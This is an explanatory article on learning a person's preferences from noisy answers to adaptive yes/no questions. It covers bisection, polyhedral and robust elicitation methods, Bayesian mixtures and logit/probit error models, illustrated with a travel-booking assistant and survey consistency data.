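# Learning a person's preferences from noisy answers to adaptive binary questions

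## What is being learned, and what does a choice between two options reveal?

Preference elicitation means working out what a person wants from their answers to questions. Economists, market researchers, health researchers and developers of AI systems all do it, usually because someone or some software must later choose on the person's behalf or guess what the person will choose. They often ask whether the person would take a particular deal, because most people can answer that, but few can say offhand what an hour of their time is worth.

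The questioner is trying to learn the person's utility function, a rule that gives every option a number so that the person prefers the option with the higher number. The task becomes manageable when a few unknown quantities, called preference parameters, determine the whole function. A binary question, which computer scientists also call a query or a pairwise comparison, asks the person to choose one of two options. A questionnaire is adaptive when the questioner uses the answers so far to pick the next question, as an optician does when swapping lenses.

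### The travel assistant

Suppose a software assistant books travel for one person and must learn theta, the most that person would pay, in dollars, to arrive an hour earlier. The only information it starts with is that theta lies between 0 and 64, and it can only ask "would you pay x dollars?" for an x it chooses.

That question compares two flights that are alike except that one lands an hour sooner and costs x dollars more. Measured in dollars, the earlier flight has a utility of theta − x and the later one has a utility of 0. The person should therefore say yes when x is below theta and no when x is above it. At x = theta, the indifference point, the two flights are equally good and the person could give either answer.

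Suppose theta is 41. The assistant asks about $32 and gets a yes, which puts theta between 32 and 64. It then asks about $48 and gets a no, which narrows the range to 32–48. A questionnaire fixed in advance might have asked about $10 and $20 next, even though the first yes had already settled those answers. Still, a single answer reveals little, because people with thetas of 33 and 63 would both say yes to $32.

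Real trips differ in more than one respect. The usual extension, analysed in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024), describes each option by a list of features and takes utility to be a weighted sum of them. The unknown is now the vector of weights, w. When a person compares two options, only the difference d between their feature lists matters. The person prefers the first option if w·d (the sum of each weight times its difference) is positive, and the second if it is negative. The weight vectors for which w·d is zero form a plane, and each side of the plane is a half-space. The answer places w in one of these two half-spaces.

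Multiplying every weight by ten would not change any answer, so the scale of the weights has to be set by convention. Ge and colleagues make the weights add up to one. The travel example sets the weight of a dollar at 1, so theta is in dollars.

The assistant may also need to learn a second unknown, c, the number of dollars the person would pay to avoid changing planes. Suppose it offers a flight that lands two hours earlier, costs $50 more and adds one change. A yes means that 2·theta − c is more than 50. On a graph of c against theta, the pairs of values that satisfy this lie on one side of a straight line. A theta of 30 with a c of 5 fits the yes, and so does a theta of 60 with a c of 65, but a theta of 30 with a c of 20 does not. The answer constrains the two unknowns jointly, and estimating each one separately takes further questions whose dividing lines have different slopes.

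Choices between gambles can be described in the same way, and much of the evidence on noisy answers comes from them. Under expected utility theory, a gamble is worth the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) treats the utilities of the prizes as the unknowns. The difference between the two gambles' probabilities then takes the place of d, and an answer again picks out a half-space.

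### Who asks such questions

Market researchers call the method conjoint analysis: respondents see two products, each a bundle of attributes, and pick one. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, estimate that it is used in about 14,000 surveys a year. Political scientists also use it to study preferences about candidates and policies. Experimental economists ask about gambles. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, had subjects answer 100 such questions on two occasions and fitted rival theories of risk to the answers. In medicine, similar comparisons can show how a patient weighs a treatment's benefits against its burdens. AI developers collect people's judgements of which of two outputs is better, fit a utility function to them and train language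 models to score well on it. Ge and colleagues also list kidney exchange and recommendation systems as applications.

### Asking the same question twice

So far the person has answered every question correctly, but people don't always do so. A response error is an answer that goes against the person's underlying preference, and a noisy answer is one that may contain such an error. Chen and Liu mention limited attention, changes of mood and misperception of the question as causes. A change in the preference itself is not a response error. For example, a traveller who has a wedding to get to will pay more for the hour, so a yes to $60 that day is not an error.

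No one can observe theta directly, so a single wrong answer usually goes unnoticed. The simplest way to detect noise without modeling it is to repeat the question. If the two answers differ and the preference hasn't changed, one of them was an error.

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, list three conditions for the test: nothing material has changed between the two askings, the respondent does not remember the first one, and those who drop out in between are no more or less consistent than those who stay. A long gap makes respondents more likely to forget the first asking, but it makes the other two conditions harder to meet. Clayton and colleagues avoided this tradeoff by repeating a question only moments later, with other questions of the same kind in between. None of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing. That works because a table of candidate attributes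 is hard to remember. "Would you pay $32?" is easy to remember, so the travel assistant would have to disguise the repeat.

Turning disagreement into an error rate takes one line of algebra. Let p be the chance of an error, the same both times, and let the two errors be independent. The answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). If people agree with themselves 80% of the time, then 2p(1 − p) = 0.2, and

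p = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.2)) / 2 ≈ 0.11.

About one answer in nine goes against the person's preference. The error rate is more than half the disagreement rate because in about 1.3% of cases the person is wrong both times, so their answers agree.

The formula also underestimates the error rate when some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions produce no errors and the other half produce 40% disagreement. Overall disagreement is still 20%, but the hard questions have an error rate of about 28%, so the average error rate is 14%, higher than the formula's 11%.

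### How often people contradict themselves

For choices between gambles, Chen and Liu give an average consistency of about 75 to 85%, which the formula converts to error rates of roughly 15 to 8%. The only source they cite for this range is Hey (2001), *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*. Hey gave each subject the same set of gamble pairs five times, in a new random order each time. Each gamble had up to three of four possible prizes, with probabilities in eighths shown as segments of a circle. Noise fell with repetition for some subjects but stayed high for others.

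But Hey's own average falls outside the range. *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn, 2024) reports it as 89.8%, covering only consecutive rounds. The range therefore describes Hey's experiment poorly, though it may well be a fair summary of others.

Spicer and colleagues used a design similar to Hey's and got a figure in the middle of the range. Each participant saw the same 50 pairs of gambles four times in one session, with prizes from −£1 to £5, and was paid for one randomly picked choice. Excluding 11 inattentive people and three pairs used as attention checks left 155 people and 47 pairs. Across the six possible comparisons between two rounds, people made the same choice 80.7% of the time. Agreement fell as the rounds got further apart, which may explain part of Hey's higher number. Keeping the questions in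 the same order made no difference.

Agreement is slightly lower in surveys about politics and policy. Clayton and colleagues replicated eight published conjoint studies and found agreement between 73.0 and 80.7%, with an average of 77%. Jenke and King found almost the same average over 53 surveys. Better wording did not clearly help. When they compared four older election-survey questions with improved versions, none of the differences in instability was statistically distinguishable from zero. Simpler questions do seem to help. In one survey that Clayton and colleagues repeated after about a week, agreement was 87 to 97% for plain questions about party and policy and 79.5% for the conjoint questions.

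Adaptive questionnaires are especially prone to inconsistent answers because they home in on the indifference point, where the options are hardest to tell apart. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects repeated the last step of such a series and made the same choice only 70.8% of the time. In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, which used adaptive questions about health outcomes, the figure was 76% at the third step. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), the average subject switched choices on slightly more than 29% of 91 pairs of gambles with fairly close expected values.

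| Source of the figure | What people answered twice | Same answer | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey, as reported by Spicer and colleagues | Gambles, adjacent rounds | 89.8% | 5% |
| Spicer and colleagues | Gambles, all rounds of one session | 80.7% | 11% |
| Clayton and colleagues | Conjoint questions, eight studies | 77% | 13% |
| Jenke and King | Mostly conjoint questions, 53 surveys | 77% | 13% |
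| *Ambiguity preferences for health* | Third step of an adaptive series | 76% | 14% |
| *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* | Gambles with close expected values | about 71% | 18% |
| *Experience and rationality under risk* | Last step of an adaptive series | 70.8% | 18% |

The lowest figure comes from *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, where 57.9% of choices matched. Respondents there could also decline both services, which gave them three possible answers. The formula doesn't apply in that case, and guessing would match only about a third of the time.

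The evidence is mixed on whether the error rate depends on how close the options are. Spicer and colleagues found that people were more consistent when the gambles' expected values were further apart, and the logit model, the standard statistical description of such answers, makes a similar assumption. Clayton and colleagues found no systematic sign of this pattern in realistic conjoint questions. The two results may be compatible, because two candidates with very different profiles can still be about equally attractive to a given voter. The difference between profiles is therefore a weak guide to the difference in utility.

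People who often change their answers may still have an underlying preference. In the experiment with 91 gamble pairs, the majority's choice changed between the two occasions for only four pairs. Glöckner and Pachur (2012) fitted a model of risky choice to each person's answers in two sessions a week apart and found that the estimates of every parameter correlated between sessions. In the health experiment, indifference points from the original and repeated series had a rank correlation of 0.92 for risky choices, even though a quarter of the answers had changed.

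Consistent answers are not necessarily correct, though. Participants in the experiment by Spicer and colleagues grew more consistent from round to round without getting any closer to the choices that maximize expected value or expected utility. They increasingly followed simple rules of thumb. Repeating a question also won't reveal that someone misreads it the same way every time.

A single answer can reveal an error when one option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, because choosing the other is then a mistake whatever the person's weights are. For example, the travel assistant could offer two flights that are identical except for price. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Johnson and colleagues that about 10 to 20% of people pick the worse option in such pairs. This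 is a share of people, not of answers, so it can't be converted into p. Proposed explanations include inattention and misunderstanding, which could also affect the person's other answers.

### Knowing, predicting, deciding

How much this noise matters depends on what the answers are used for. One aim is to estimate the parameters. For example, the assistant reports that theta is 41 and is judged by how close that estimate is to the true value.

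Another goal is to predict choices, which can be much easier. Suppose the assistant only sees flights that cost $5 or $60 extra, and the person accepts the first and refuses the second. The assistant can predict every choice of that kind, even though theta could be anything from 5 to 60. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this. When questions are drawn at random and answered without error, on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons are enough to predict new preferences, where m is the number of features, ε is the tolerated share of wrong predictions and δ is the probability of exceeding that share. They also show that no comparable guarantee for recovering the weights holds for every distribution of questions, even without noise. If the learner can choose the questions, it can also recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise.

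Slips limit how accurately a person's answers can be predicted. If 11% of answers are independent slips, perfect knowledge of someone's preferences predicts only 89% of their answers, and copying their previous answer to the same question predicts 80%. *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* uses the second method as a benchmark, predicting people's choices from the ones they made a week or more earlier. Ge and colleagues avoid this limit by scoring predictions against the true preference, without the slips.

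The last aim is to make a good decision for the person. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, contrasts measurement, where the goal is to reduce uncertainty, with reward maximisation, where the goal is to manage uncertainty while acting. If the earlier flight costs $20 extra and theta lies between 32 and 48, the assistant should book it without asking anything more. Mistakes also differ in how much utility they lose. If the true theta is 41 and the estimate is 39, turning down a $40 upgrade is simply an error in terms of prediction, but it loses the traveller only $1 of utility. If the estimate is 15, turning down the $20 upgrade loses $21.

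## How does questioning by elimination work, and why does one wrong answer break it?

If people never answered wrongly, the travel assistant could find theta by elimination. It would start with every value between 0 and 64 and, after each answer, remove the values inconsistent with it. The remaining values form the feasible set, which machine learning researchers call the version space.

### Halving the range

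The assistant does best by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time, which is called bisection. If theta is $41, a yes to $32 and a no to $48 leave a range of $32–$48. A yes to $40, a no to $44 and a no to $42 then narrow it to $40–$42. The sixth question, at $41, happens to fall on the indifference point, so either answer leaves a range $1 wide with $41 at one end.

Every answer halves the range, so its width after n questions is 64/2ⁿ dollars. Six questions bring it down to $1, and 13 bring it below one cent. No other choice of yes/no questions can guarantee a narrower range. Six yes/no answers have only 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, so they sort the values of theta into at most 64 groups, and 64 groups that cover $64 can't all be narrower than $1.

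When there are several weights, the assistant can bisect them one at a time. Suppose c, the amount the person would pay to avoid changing planes, also lies between 0 and 64. Six questions about arrival times and six about changes are enough to find both to within $1. With d weights, fixing the scale leaves d − 1 unknowns, so bisection takes about (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε) questions, where ε is the tolerated error as a share of the starting range.

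*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) proves that every method needs at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions. The proof uses a set of weight vectors spaced so widely that no single estimate is within ε of two of them. About (1/ε)^(d−1) such vectors fit into the space of weights. Respondents may also answer "too close to call", so each question has three possible answers and Q questions have at most 3^Q combinations. If that is fewer than the number of vectors, two of the vectors must lead to the same answers, and the estimate will be off by more than ε for at least one of them. Q must therefore be large enough for 3^Q to reach the number of vectors, which gives the bound. The algorithm of Ge and colleagues comes close to this minimum, using on the order of d·log(d/ε) questions.

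These counts are low because utility is a weighted sum. If the assistant knew only that more of each feature is never worse, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of features. Zilberstein and colleagues show this even for the easier task of finding the outcome that is best for two people together.

### The polyhedral method

In conjoint analysis an answer usually involves several weights at once. It then cuts through the space of weights at an angle, and it's less obvious where the middle is. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2003), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, proposed a way of choosing such questions. The feasible set is a polyhedron, a region bounded by flat faces. Some of the faces come from the starting assumptions, for example that no weight is negative, and the others come from answers. Each round has four steps:

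1. Find the polyhedron's analytic centre, the point for which the product of the distances to all the faces is largest. This point is the current estimate of the weights.
2. Fit an ellipsoid around the polyhedron, centred on that point, and find its longest axis. This is the direction in which the weights are most uncertain.
3. Take the two points where the axis meets the polyhedron's surface. For each one, design the product that a person with those weights would like best, subject to a limit on how much a person with the central weights would value it.
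4. Ask the person to choose between the two products, and keep the part of the polyhedron that agrees with the answer.

The limit in step 3 means that someone with the central weights would find the two products about equally good, so the cut passes close to the centre and leaves two parts of similar size. The cut also runs roughly across the longest axis, which shortens the polyhedron in that direction. With a single unknown, the polyhedron is an interval, its analytic centre is the midpoint, and the method is bisection.

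The method also works with more than two options per question, since choosing one of four products gives three inequalities instead of one. Toubia, Hauser and Simester used it that way in a study for a university revising its executive education programmes. The 354 respondents chose among sets of four programmes that varied on eight features.

Halving a polyhedron's volume doesn't always make the weights more certain. If a cut runs lengthwise through a long, thin polyhedron, the polyhedron can lose half its volume and stay just as long. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that the cuts need not be exactly perpendicular to the longest axis and that consecutive cuts can be almost parallel. The method works well in practice, but there is no proof that the polyhedron shrinks to a single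 point.

Wei and colleagues give a variant that does have a proven guarantee. They find the smallest ball containing the polyhedron and make one cut through its centre for each unknown, all at right angles. With m unknowns, the remaining region fits in a ball whose radius is √(1 − 1/m) times the old one. For the travel assistant's theta and c, every two questions shrink the radius by at least 29%, so 24 questions always shrink it at least 64-fold, though fewer may be enough. Bisecting theta and c separately takes only 12 questions, and the guaranteed count grows roughly with the square of the number of unknowns. The proof also requires every answer to be correct.

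### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose the assistant uses a fixed list of prices instead: $10, $20, $30, $40, $50 and $60. A person with a theta of 41 should accept the first four and refuse the last two. If they refuse $30 by mistake, the assistant has to find a theta below 30 and above 40. No such value exists, so the feasible set is empty and elimination gives no estimate.

The contradiction shows that at least one answer was wrong, but not which one. If the assistant drops the no to $30, theta lies between 40 and 50. If it drops the yes to $40, theta lies between 20 and 30. Each explanation requires exactly one error.

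Answers can contradict each other only when some questions are redundant, meaning that correct answers to the others would already have settled them. Redundancy therefore helps catch mistakes. At an error rate of 15%, the top of the range that Chen and Liu's figures imply, the person makes at least one error in the list 62% of the time. The errors produce a contradiction in 46% of all cases, so the assistant notices about three in four of the faulty questionnaires. It misses the ones whose answers would all be correct for someone else. For example, a person who refuses $40 by mistake gives the same answers as someone with a theta of 35.

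The drawback of a fixed list is lower precision. Six prices on the list can only place theta within $10, whereas six bisection questions place it within $1.

### Errors that go unnoticed

With bisection, the assistant never asks a redundant question. Every price it tries lies inside the remaining range, so both answers are possible and the feasible set can't become empty. The assistant therefore can't catch an error, because no answer can contradict the earlier ones.

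Suppose the person with a theta of 41 correctly accepts $32 but then accepts $48 by mistake. The range becomes 48–64, which excludes the true value. The assistant next asks about $56, $52, $50 and $49. The person correctly refuses all four, and the assistant concludes that theta is between 48 and 49. Five of the six answers were correct, and all six are consistent with one another.

The polyhedral method has the same weakness. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, show that after one wrong choice the estimate can get no closer to the true weights than the border of the region that the answer wrongly kept. They also explain the problem using Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible set of weights after an answer. Elimination is equivalent to assuming that people never give an answer that disagrees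 with their weights. One answer that disagrees with a set of weights therefore reduces the probability of that set to zero, and no later answer can raise it.

If errors are independent and each answer is wrong with probability p, the true value remains after n questions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 15%, this probability is 0.85⁶ ≈ 38% after six questions and 0.85²⁰ ≈ 4% after twenty. A lower error rate only slows this decline. The table also includes the error rates implied by the experiments of Hey (5%) and Spicer and colleagues (11%).

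| Error rate per answer | Truth survives 6 questions | 20 questions | 40 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 36% | 13% |
| 11% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 15% | 38% | 4% | 0.2% |

Assuming a constant error rate probably makes these figures too optimistic for bisection, because bisection moves towards the questions people find hardest. In the example without errors, four of the six prices are within $3 of theta. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time when the price is $7 or $9 away from theta, 30% of the time at $3 and 40% of the time at $1. The sixth price equals theta, so neither answer to it is wrong. The chance that theta is never eliminated is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 20%. These rates are made up, but adaptive series had some of the highest error rates in the studies above.

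However, errors on hard questions do less damage. After a wrong answer at price x, every correct answer moves the range towards x, so the final estimate is about as far from theta as x was. If a person with a theta of 41 answers wrongly at $40, the estimate is off by only a dollar or so. If someone with a theta of 63 isn't paying attention and refuses $32, the estimate is $31 too low. A second error can't repair the first, because it can only move the range further from theta.

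The assistant could repeat each question and take the majority answer, but this requires more questions. The other repairs still use a feasible set but remove values from it less strictly.

### A margin on every answer

One option is to treat each answer as only roughly correct. When a person prefers x to y, Zilberstein and colleagues keep every weight vector w for which w·(x − y) is at least −δ, where δ is a fixed margin, instead of at least zero, as strict elimination requires. If the travel assistant uses a margin of $8, a mistaken yes to $48 removes only values below $40, so $41 remains.

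If no answer is ever off by more than the margin δ, the true weights stay in the feasible set, and once that set is less than ε across, any estimate in it is within ε of the truth. But the margin widens the range. If the person has accepted $40 and refused $42, a margin of $8 leaves every value from $32 to $50 feasible, and more questions in between can't bring the width below $16 unless some of the answers conflict. A margin also does little against inattention, because a person with a theta of 41 who refuses $10 has made an error of $31, well outside an $8 margin.

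Zilberstein and colleagues developed their method to learn how people weigh six results of the US system for allocating donor hearts, such as life years gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. It begins with up to 30 questions that cut through the analytic centre. It then works through a long list of candidate outcomes. The person ranks a small sample of them, and the method deletes the candidates that the ranking shows to be inferior.

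Small errors can be a problem in the second phase because a deletion may depend on several answers. If the method adds up answers with multipliers that total B, errors of up to δ in each answer can add up to B·δ, which can be very large if B has no limit. Limiting B prevents this, but the method then deletes fewer candidates, and the proven bound on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed to apply.

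In simulations with six weights and no errors, the combined method needed fewer than about 50 questions to estimate a weight vector of length 1 to within 0.05. Even 250 randomly chosen questions weren't enough. Zilberstein and colleagues then added random errors of up to 0.1 to the comparisons. The algorithm of Ge and colleagues, which is about as fast when there are no errors, lost the most accuracy. The combined method had 30% less error than that algorithm, but with the largest errors in the comparisons, its estimates were only known to be within 0.35 of the true weights, seven times the target. None of the simulated errors exceeded the stated limit, so the simulations didn't test the effect of inattentive answers.

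The 26 people who completed the actual survey answered an average of 40 questions (range 17 to 74), followed by ten random questions as a check. The fitted weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the check answers, or 80.0% excluding those marked "too close to call". With those answers still excluded, accuracy rose to 93.6% when Zilberstein and colleagues also counted predictions that missed by no more than 0.1 as correct.

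The figure should have been 100% if the guarantee had held. When the weights are within 0.05 of the truth, the predicted difference between two outcomes can be off by at most about 0.07, so something else was wrong for about 6% of the answers. The person may have made a mistake on the check question, an earlier mistake may have excluded the true weights, or the person's preferences may not be a weighted sum.

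### A cap on the number of wrong answers

Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) limit how many answers can be wrong instead of how wrong each one can be. In the description by Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*), each answer gets a yes/no variable that records whether to reverse it, and an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, keeps the number of reversals within this limit. The true weights stay feasible as long as the person makes no more errors than the limit allows, however large those errors are, so the method can handle an inattentive click.

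In the bisection example, the assistant received a yes to $32, a mistaken yes to $48, and a no to each of $56, $52, $50 and $49. If it allows for one error, the feasible set grows from $48–$49 to $32–$50. This range contains $41, but it is 18 times as wide. To narrow it again, the assistant must ask about prices between $32 and $48, which it would otherwise have considered settled.

The set can also split into separate pieces. In the fixed list where the person refused $30 but accepted $40, allowing one error leaves $20–30 and $40–50, with nothing in between. With 20 answers and up to three errors, there are 1,351 combinations of answers to reverse, so the method needs integer programming.

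The cap has to be higher than the average number of errors. At an error rate of 15%, a person makes three errors in 20 answers on average, but makes more than three about 35% of the time. The assistant has to allow six to be at least 95% sure of keeping the true value. Vayanos and colleagues also object that the cap treats all errors alike, whether a person rejects an option they strongly prefer or confuses two nearly equal ones. The feasible set therefore contains many unlikely weights.

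### A budget for the total error

Vayanos and colleagues let each answer be off by some amount but limit the sum of these errors to a budget, Γ. With a budget of $10, the assistant can allow for one error of $7 and another of $3, or for ten errors of $1. The feasible set stays in one piece, and ordinary linear programming can handle it.

This approach has been applied to decisions such as choosing a policy for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. The system recommends the option with the highest worst-case utility over the feasible set, or the one with the smallest worst-case regret. If theta could be anywhere from 40 to 56, a cautious travel assistant would book the earlier flight for $38 extra but not for $45. The result is guaranteed to be no worse than the calculated worst case, provided the total error stays within Γ.

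To choose Γ, Vayanos and colleagues suggest starting from the size of the random errors in utility. If these follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they set

Γ = 2σ·√K·erf⁻¹(2p − 1),

where K is the number of questions, p is the desired probability that the budget is large enough, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. For ten questions, a σ of $5 and a p of 95%, Γ comes to about $37. A single yes to $32 then rules out nothing, because the person might have been $37 off. But five yeses at about $32 have to share the budget, so theta can't be below 32 − 37/5, or about $24.60. Redundant questions are useful here too.

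Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the formula, whereas the budget adds up their sizes, so Γ could be too small for a long questionnaire. If the answers conflict by more than the budget allows, the feasible set is still empty, but this at least shows that Γ was too low.

Another drawback is computing time. Vayanos and colleagues prove that finding the best set of questions is NP-hard when the options to recommend are discrete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Their exact formulation grows exponentially with the number of questions, and for adaptive questionnaires they use a cautious approximation. Johnston, Vossler and colleagues arranged the calculations so that participants on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, didn't have to wait for the next question (*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, 2023).

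### Lowering probabilities instead of removing values

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia drop the strict boundary. They assume that a person picks the better option with a fixed probability, say 85%, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. An answer then lowers the probability of the values that disagree with it but never rules them out.

This already helps with the six answers from the bisection example. Suppose all values of theta were equally likely at the start. For each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a value by 0.85 if the value agrees with the answer and by 0.15 if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Elimination put theta between 48 and 49, but Bayes' rule gives that range a probability of only 20%. It gives 55% to the range 32–48, which contains the true value. Four refusals in a row just above $48 are a reason to doubt the yes to $48. Each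 value between 32 and 48 disagrees with only that yes, which makes it less than a fifth as likely as a value between 48 and 49, but the range is 16 times as wide.

The calculation is harder with several weights, so Toubia, Hauser and Garcia use a shortcut. After a two-option question that splits the polyhedron evenly, they represent the new probabilities as a mixture, with a mixture weight of 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.7 on the half that agrees with the answer and 0.3 on the whole polyhedron. This treats the person as answering from preference 70% of the time and tossing a coin otherwise. The agreeing half gets 0.7 plus half of 0.3, which is the required 0.85. After q questions the mixture has up to 2^q polyhedra, one for each set of answers that might have come from preference. That can be 65,536 after 16 questions, so the program drops the polyhedra with the smallest mixture weights when it runs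 out of time.

Toubia and colleagues tested this on simulated people who answered eight questions about products with four features. The four groups of 1,000 people differed in how accurately people answered and how much their preferences varied. The table shows the typical error in the weights (the root mean squared error) as a fraction of the average size of a weight. Hierarchical Bayes estimates each person's weights partly from everyone else's answers. The informative prior is a rough advance guess at how weights vary in the population.

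| Questions chosen by | Weights estimated by | Low accuracy, varied preferences | Low accuracy, similar preferences | High accuracy, varied preferences | High accuracy, similar preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Elimination | 0.778 | 0.877 | 0.680 | 0.702 |
| Elimination | Mixture | 0.648 | 0.708 | 0.613 | 0.623 |
| Mixture | Mixture | 0.645 | 0.713 | 0.620 | 0.633 |
| Random | Hierarchical Bayes | 0.669 | 0.645 | 0.583 | 0.489 |
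| Elimination | Hierarchical Bayes | 0.599 | 0.630 | 0.497 | 0.441 |
| Mixture | Hierarchical Bayes | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.487 | 0.438 |
| Mixture with informative prior | Hierarchical Bayes | 0.584 | 0.595 | 0.448 | 0.392 |

Allowing for wrong answers helped much more in interpreting the answers than in choosing the questions. With the same questions, estimating preferences with the mixture instead of elimination reduced the error by 10 to 19%. When preferences were estimated with hierarchical Bayes, choosing the questions with the mixture reduced the error by only 1 to 3%. Elimination's questions compared worst with the alternatives for people who answered inaccurately and had similar preferences. In that group, the error was 0.630 with elimination's questions and 0.604 with a conventional fixed design.

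Even the best combination was off by about 40% of an average weight, so eight questions are too few to estimate the weights of four features precisely. The program also had an advantage in the simulations, because its assumed error rate came from the true population averages.

In the field test, 2,255 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand each answered two sets of ten designed questions about wines that differed in closure, type, origin, winery and price. They then ranked six cases of wine. Most had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case they had ranked highly, but Australians ranked the cases hypothetically for legal reasons. Toubia and colleagues measured how well each method's predicted ranking correlated with the consumer's actual ranking.

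Hierarchical Bayes predicted best, with an average correlation of 0.41. The mixture averaged 0.37 and elimination 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. Questions chosen with the mixture led to slightly better predictions than questions tailored to the average consumer (0.48 against 0.45 in Australia and New Zealand, and 0.30 against 0.29 in the United States). The overall difference just missed significance at the 5% level.

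But the experiment wasn't designed to compare the mixture's questions with those of plain elimination. Only 204 Australians answered both kinds, because of a programming error. The mixture did better among them, but the sample was too small for a significant result. The field test therefore supports adapting questions to each person more than it supports allowing for wrong answers when choosing the questions.

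### Where the limits come from

The margin, the cap and the budget can guarantee that the true value stays in the feasible set only if somebody knows in advance how large or how numerous the errors can be. If the limit is too low, the assistant can lose the true value without noticing, as in plain bisection, and if it is too high, the range stays too wide to be useful. You can't work out the right limit from the answers to a bisection, because they never contradict each other. You need redundant questions or data from other people. Toubia and colleagues, for example, estimated their error rate from 66 respondents in a pretest.

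The mixture needs an error rate too, but a wrong guess at the rate is less harmful because it doesn't exclude any value of theta. In simulations by Toubia and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of assumed rates, and got worse only when they assumed that people choose almost at random or almost never make mistakes. The drawback is that the assistant can say only that theta is probably between 32 and 48, since no number of answers will prove it.

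## How do choice experiments turn inconsistent answers into estimates?

In most choice experiments, researchers set no limit on errors but assume that they follow a probability distribution with one or two unknown parameters. They estimate those parameters together with the person's preferences. A wrong answer then has some probability, say 12%, so the travel assistant can calculate how well each value of theta fits all the answers, including the ones that conflict.

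### Random utility

Choice experiments usually start with the random utility model. Each time a person chooses, every option has its true utility plus a random error, and the person picks the option with the higher total. When the assistant asks "would you pay x dollars?", the earlier flight has a total of theta − x + ε₁ and the later one has a total of ε₂. The person says yes if ε₂ − ε₁ is smaller than theta − x.

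To turn this into a probability, most researchers assume that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The chance that an error is below e is exp(−exp(−e/s)), where the noise scale s, in dollars here, sets how large the errors are. The other assumptions, listed in Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model*, are that the errors are independent and all have the same distribution.

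Let v stand for theta − x, and suppose the earlier flight's error happens to be e. The person says yes if the later flight's error is below e + v. Averaging over all values of e, with f as the density of the errors, gives

P(yes) = ∫ f(e) · exp(−exp(−(e + v)/s)) de.

Now substitute t = exp(−e/s). The density term f(e) de becomes exp(−t) dt, the other factor becomes exp(−t·exp(−v/s)), and t runs from zero to infinity:

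P(yes) = ∫ exp(−t·(1 + exp(−v/s))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−v/s)).

This is the logistic function, and the model that uses it is called the logit model. With two options, it is also called the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate one's chance of beating the other.

At the indifference point, v is zero and the chance of a yes is one half. The odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of about 2.7 for every s dollars between the price and theta. If s is $5, a person errs 27% of the time when the price is $5 away from theta and 12% of the time when it is $10 away. AI researchers usually use β = 1/s, a consistency parameter that ranges from zero for a person who answers at random to infinity for one who never errs.

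The probit model assumes normally distributed errors instead. The chance of a yes is then Φ((theta − x)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. It is the older of the two models. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) traces random utility back to a probit model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Orme and Hey also used normal errors for their 100 gambles.

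The choice between logit and probit hardly matters for close questions. Up to a gap of $10, a probit model with a σ of $8.50 gives almost the same error rates as a logit model with an s of $5. The models differ on easy questions because the logit has heavier tails, which, as Chen and Liu note, leave more room for aberrant answers. At a gap of $30, the logit model predicts one error in about 400 answers and the probit model one in about 5,000.

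### Three kinds of error

In both models, errors are more frequent near the indifference point. Two common alternatives are a constant error rate and a logit model with occasional lapses of attention. The table shows how often a person would answer wrongly under each.

| Distance between price and theta | Constant rate of 11% | Probit, σ = $8.50 | Logit, s = $5 | Logit with 10% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
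| $1 | 11% | 45% | 45% | 46% |
| $5 | 11% | 28% | 27% | 29% |
| $10 | 11% | 12% | 12% | 16% |
| $20 | 11% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 7% |
| $30 | 11% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 5% |

A constant error rate suits slips unrelated to the question, such as pressing the wrong button. Camerer and Harless (1994) used one to compare theories of risky choice in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*. A constant rate is less plausible for prices near theta, because it implies that someone who would pay at most $41 is as likely to refuse a price of $10 as a price of $40.

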